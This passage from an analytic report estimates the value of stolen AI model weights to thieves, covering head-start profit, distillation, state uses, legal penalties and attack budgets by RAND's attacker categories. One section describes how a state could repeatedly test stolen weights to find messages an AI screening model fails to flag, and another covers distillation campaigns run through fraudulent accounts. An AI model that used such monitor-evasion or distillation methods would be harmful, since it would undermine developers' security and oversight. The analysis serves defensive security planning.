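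Using a different index, Epoch AI found that the lag averaged four months between January and May 2026. The six months in the example is therefore towards the long end for general ability, and a four-month lead would be worth $160 million. But both measurements start from a proprietary model's public release, and as Raschka notes, developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A thief that takes a model before its release could therefore get a longer lead.

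The example also assumes that the stolen model keeps its full advantage for six months and then loses it all at once. If free models closed the gap steadily over those six months, the extra profit would average $20 million a month and total $120 million. The gap actually closes in jumps as developers release new models, so the total is probably between the two estimates.

The cost of reproducing a model falls as well. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research showing that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $350 million to match a year later, even if chips became no cheaper. If weights were valued at their original cost, as CSC's expert valued old programming work, the figure would soon be several times too high.

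The theft can be worth more than the length of the lead suggests, partly because customers may stay after the lead has gone, as they did when Renesas used its head start to get its light sensor approved. If customers who stay bring in an extra $5 million a month for two more years, they add $120 million.

The other is continued access. A thief who stays undetected inside a developer's network could take the next model too. If that model also had a six-month lead, the two together would be worth $480 million. The lawsuits over memory chips and business software mostly concerned files that someone took once or over a limited period, so their figures are a poor guide to the value of lasting access.

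### Distillation as a cheaper substitute

A company can also imitate a model without stealing anything from the developer's computers. In distillation, it sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Doing it with a competitor's model usually breaks the terms of service.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A later accusation against Alibaba brought the total to at least 44.8 million, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the American think tank SCSP. These counts come from Anthropic, an interested party.

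In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI describe distillation as the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy. The agencies find that it greatly shortens development and reduces training costs.

The answers themselves are cheap. If each exchange used 10,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) at an invented price of $20 per million tokens, all 16 million exchanges would cost $3.2 million. Distillation costs much more in total because the company also needs engineers and chips to train its own model. DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million for a training run is not a reliable estimate of that total. The three agencies call it misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that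 it also excludes earlier research and experiments.

The option of distilling a model lowers what a thief would pay for its weights. Suppose distillation takes a month and costs $30 million, and a company makes $10 million a month without the copy and $35 million a month with it. Over six months the company would make $185 million, or $155 million after paying for the distillation. With the stolen weights it would make $300 million. The weights are therefore worth at most $145 million to the company, compared with $240 million if distillation were impossible.

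How far the value falls depends on how good the copies are, which is hard to establish. The agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Claude Fable 5 scores 163 on Epoch AI's index, and Kimi K3 scores 158. But SCSP acknowledges that test scores can't show how much of Kimi K3's ability came from distillation and how much from Moonshot's own engineering.

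Distillation also makes it easier to keep up with new releases. Anthropic says that when it released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Someone who had stolen the old weights would have had to break in again to get the new ones.

Damages for stolen weights may not reflect distillation as a substitute. A court measuring a head start asks how long the thief would have needed to catch up lawfully, and it is unclear whether distillation is lawful. According to Tishler, no published decision directly addresses the question. Taking apart a product that anyone can buy is lawful, and distillation looks similar. But in *Compulife v. Newman*, an appeals court held that a company could misappropriate a collection of public insurance quotes by using a bot to gather more than 43 million of them.

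If distillation is unlawful, a court would ignore it as an alternative and might value the head start at $240 million. A thief would still compare the weights with a distilled copy and pay no more than $145 million for them.

Better defences against distillation could therefore make weights a more attractive target for theft. The agencies advise developers to detect suspicious accounts and subtly alter the answers those accounts receive. If this makes distilled copies much worse, the value of the weights moves back towards $240 million.

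### What a state might want

A state might want a model for hacking, analysing intelligence or planning military operations. These uses raise the model's value, but no court has had to estimate by how much.

A government's existing spending gives one rough way to estimate what a stolen model is worth to it. According to RAND, the US Department of Defense budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020. If a stolen model made a budget of that size 10 percent more productive for six months, the gain would be worth $185 million. At 50 percent, it would be worth $925 million. These percentages are invented and the answer depends almost entirely on them, so a state's valuation could easily be below the commercial one or several times higher.

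The lead over open-weight models may also last longer in hacking than in general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model 6 to 7 months behind in cyber capabilities in October 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute had estimated 4 to 7 months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

States can still do a good deal with models they don't have to steal. SCSP's report documents state use of DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen models. A government that can already run a capable domestic model gains from theft only the difference between that model and the stolen one.

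But a free model is no substitute for stolen weights in at least one use. Suppose a rival government relies on a particular model to screen messages for signs of espionage. A state with the weights could privately test the model as often as it liked until it found messages that the model failed to flag. An open-weight model of equal ability would have different weaknesses. The stolen weights would keep this value for as long as the rival used the model or close relatives of it, however quickly free models caught up.

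### Proof and penalties

Because it is hard to prove use and collect damages, a thief keeps more of the gain from a stolen model, though what the model can do is unchanged. This difficulty also makes court figures lower than they would be if every thief had to pay.

Outsiders can't identify stolen weights by matching numbers if the thief keeps the file on its own computers, because they can't examine it. If the thief uses the stolen model to train another one, the evidence is even weaker. Tishler describes a related problem with distillation, where a company can say it used a competitor's answers only to check its own model. Its records might look much the same whether it was checking or copying.

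Tishler also asks what happens to a start-up that unknowingly builds a product on an open-weight model that later turns out to be an unauthorised copy. The law covers people who knew, or had reason to know, that a secret was stolen, but it is unclear how that applies to a file anyone can download. An owner might therefore be unable to recover damages from the original thief, and most of those profiting from the model might owe nothing.

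Selling access to a stolen model is riskier than using it in private. A company that suddenly offers a much better model attracts attention, and any of its employees or customers might report it. To earn $50 million a month, the thief in the example would need many customers and a convincing story about where the model came from. An intelligence agency can use the weights without telling anyone and is unlikely to pay damages if caught.

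Criminal penalties may not deter an individual thief much either. Ding was sentenced to slightly less than a year, though someone who made hundreds of millions of dollars from stolen weights could expect a longer sentence.

### From value to attack budget

A thief also has to allow for failure. If *p* is the chance of success and *V* is the value of the weights to the thief, the thief should spend no more than *pV* minus expected penalties. With a 20 percent chance of success and weights worth $240 million, the limit is $48 million before penalties. A 10 percent chance of a $100 million penalty adds an expected penalty of $10 million, which lowers the limit to $38 million.

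At that limit the thief only breaks even on average, so it would usually spend less. Suppose a $10 million attack has a 15 percent chance of success and a $48 million attack has a 20 percent chance. Ignoring penalties, the cheaper attack would return $36 million on average, a gain of $26 million after costs, while the more expensive one would return $48 million and only break even.

RAND's 2024 report sorts attackers into five categories of "operational capacity" (OC), each with a maximum budget for a single operation. The last column shows the minimum chance of success at which the expected value of stealing a $240 million model would cover the full budget.

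| Category | Attackers | Budget (up to) | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some expertise, for several days | $1,000 | 0.0004% |
| OC2 | One capable professional, for several weeks | $10,000 | 0.004% |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months, or an insider | $1 million | 0.4% |
| OC4 | 100 specialists with state resources, for a year | $10 million | 4% |
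| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with state resources, for years | $1 billion | Over 100% |

The $48 million limit is almost five times the cost of an OC4 operation but less than 5 percent of the OC5 budget. Using the $1 billion saved cost instead would raise the limit to $200 million, still well short of the OC5 budget. At a 20 percent chance of success, the weights would have to be worth $5 billion to justify a $1 billion operation. Among the court measures, only the $10 billion of total research computing is high enough, but it is the furthest from what the thief in the example would gain.

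The choice between $240 million and $1 billion matters less for security than it would in court. With either figure, a developer should expect an OC4 operation to be worthwhile for a thief, but not that anyone would spend a full OC5 budget for profit alone.

However, the budgets are upper limits for each category, and an attack may cost much less. RAND warns against using the full cost of developing a state's methods to judge how likely it is to attack. A state that has already paid for its tools, staff and access can reuse them, so one more attack costs comparatively little. According to the definitions, the most capable countries can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year. Such a state might attack an AI developer even if it expected to gain only a few million dollars from the weights.

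Bribing an insider can also be cheap. Sinovel promised AMSC's engineer $1.7 million over six years. At that price, bribing people to steal a $240 million model would break even if about one attempt in 140 succeeded.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted RAND's categories and budgets in July 2026, but the cost of some attacks has fallen since RAND first published those budgets. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at about $1,000 each. Breaking into a browser is only one step towards stealing weights, and these flaws were already public. Still, an attacker with an OC2 budget of $10,000 could afford about ten such attacks, so the budgets in the table probably buy more than they did in 2024.

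*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for AI data centres that could plausibly stop OC5 attacks, the top-priority operations of the world's most capable institutions. The commercial value in the example would not justify paying the full cost of such an attack. The argument for the standard therefore has to rest on what a state might gain, how cheaply it could attack, or the harm a stolen model could do.

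### Can court figures serve as a floor?

The best argument for using court figures as a rough minimum is that they come from real thefts of technology that was harder to use than model weights. Companies took serious legal risks to obtain chip processes, battery recipes and software, and several later paid hundreds of millions of dollars. A thief can run stolen weights without rebuilding a factory or hiring the developer's engineers. States may also want the weights, for uses that no court has valued. On this view, a leading model should be worth at least as much to the best-placed thief as the technology in those cases was.

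Even a rough minimum is useful. A $10 million OC4 operation with a 20 percent chance of success is justified if the weights are worth at least $50 million. The smallest disclosed settlement between companies in the cases compared earlier was the $57.5 million that Sinovel paid AMSC. So a developer that protects its weights only against criminal gangs would be taking a considerable risk, even if the court figures are several times too high.

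The main objection is that court figures may not be a minimum for what stolen weights are worth. If free models catch up in four months and the thief has a quarter of the chips it needs, the weights in the example are worth $40 million. With a 64-day lead, they are worth about $21 million. The settlements also paid for more than the secrets, and the typical secret in federal criminal cases was worth only $2.7 million. The median company payment in the famous cases, $245 million, is close to the $240 million in the example, but the example uses invented numbers, so the match is a coincidence and doesn't support either figure.

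This objection rules out using a settlement amount as the value of a model. It is much weaker against the head-start calculation, because a developer can redo that calculation with its own estimates of the monthly advantage, the time until free models catch up and the chips available to likely thieves. Those estimates will be uncertain, but they will be about the model in question. The developer should repeat the calculation for each new model, since the previous model may already have lost its value.

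A more serious danger is that developers will treat a minimum estimate of value as a maximum. A security manager who reads that stolen technology is worth about $245 million might conclude that nobody would mount a $1 billion operation to get it. That conclusion would be reasonable about a commercial rival, but not about a state with non-commercial goals.

The value to the thief also doesn't show how much security is worth to everyone else. RAND gives public safety as a reason to protect weights, separate from the developer's commercial interest. Suppose a criminal group would make $5 million by using a stolen model to attack hospitals, and the attacks would cause $2 billion of damage. The $2 billion is a better guide to how much society should spend on preventing the theft, although the $5 million helps predict how much the group would spend on carrying it out.
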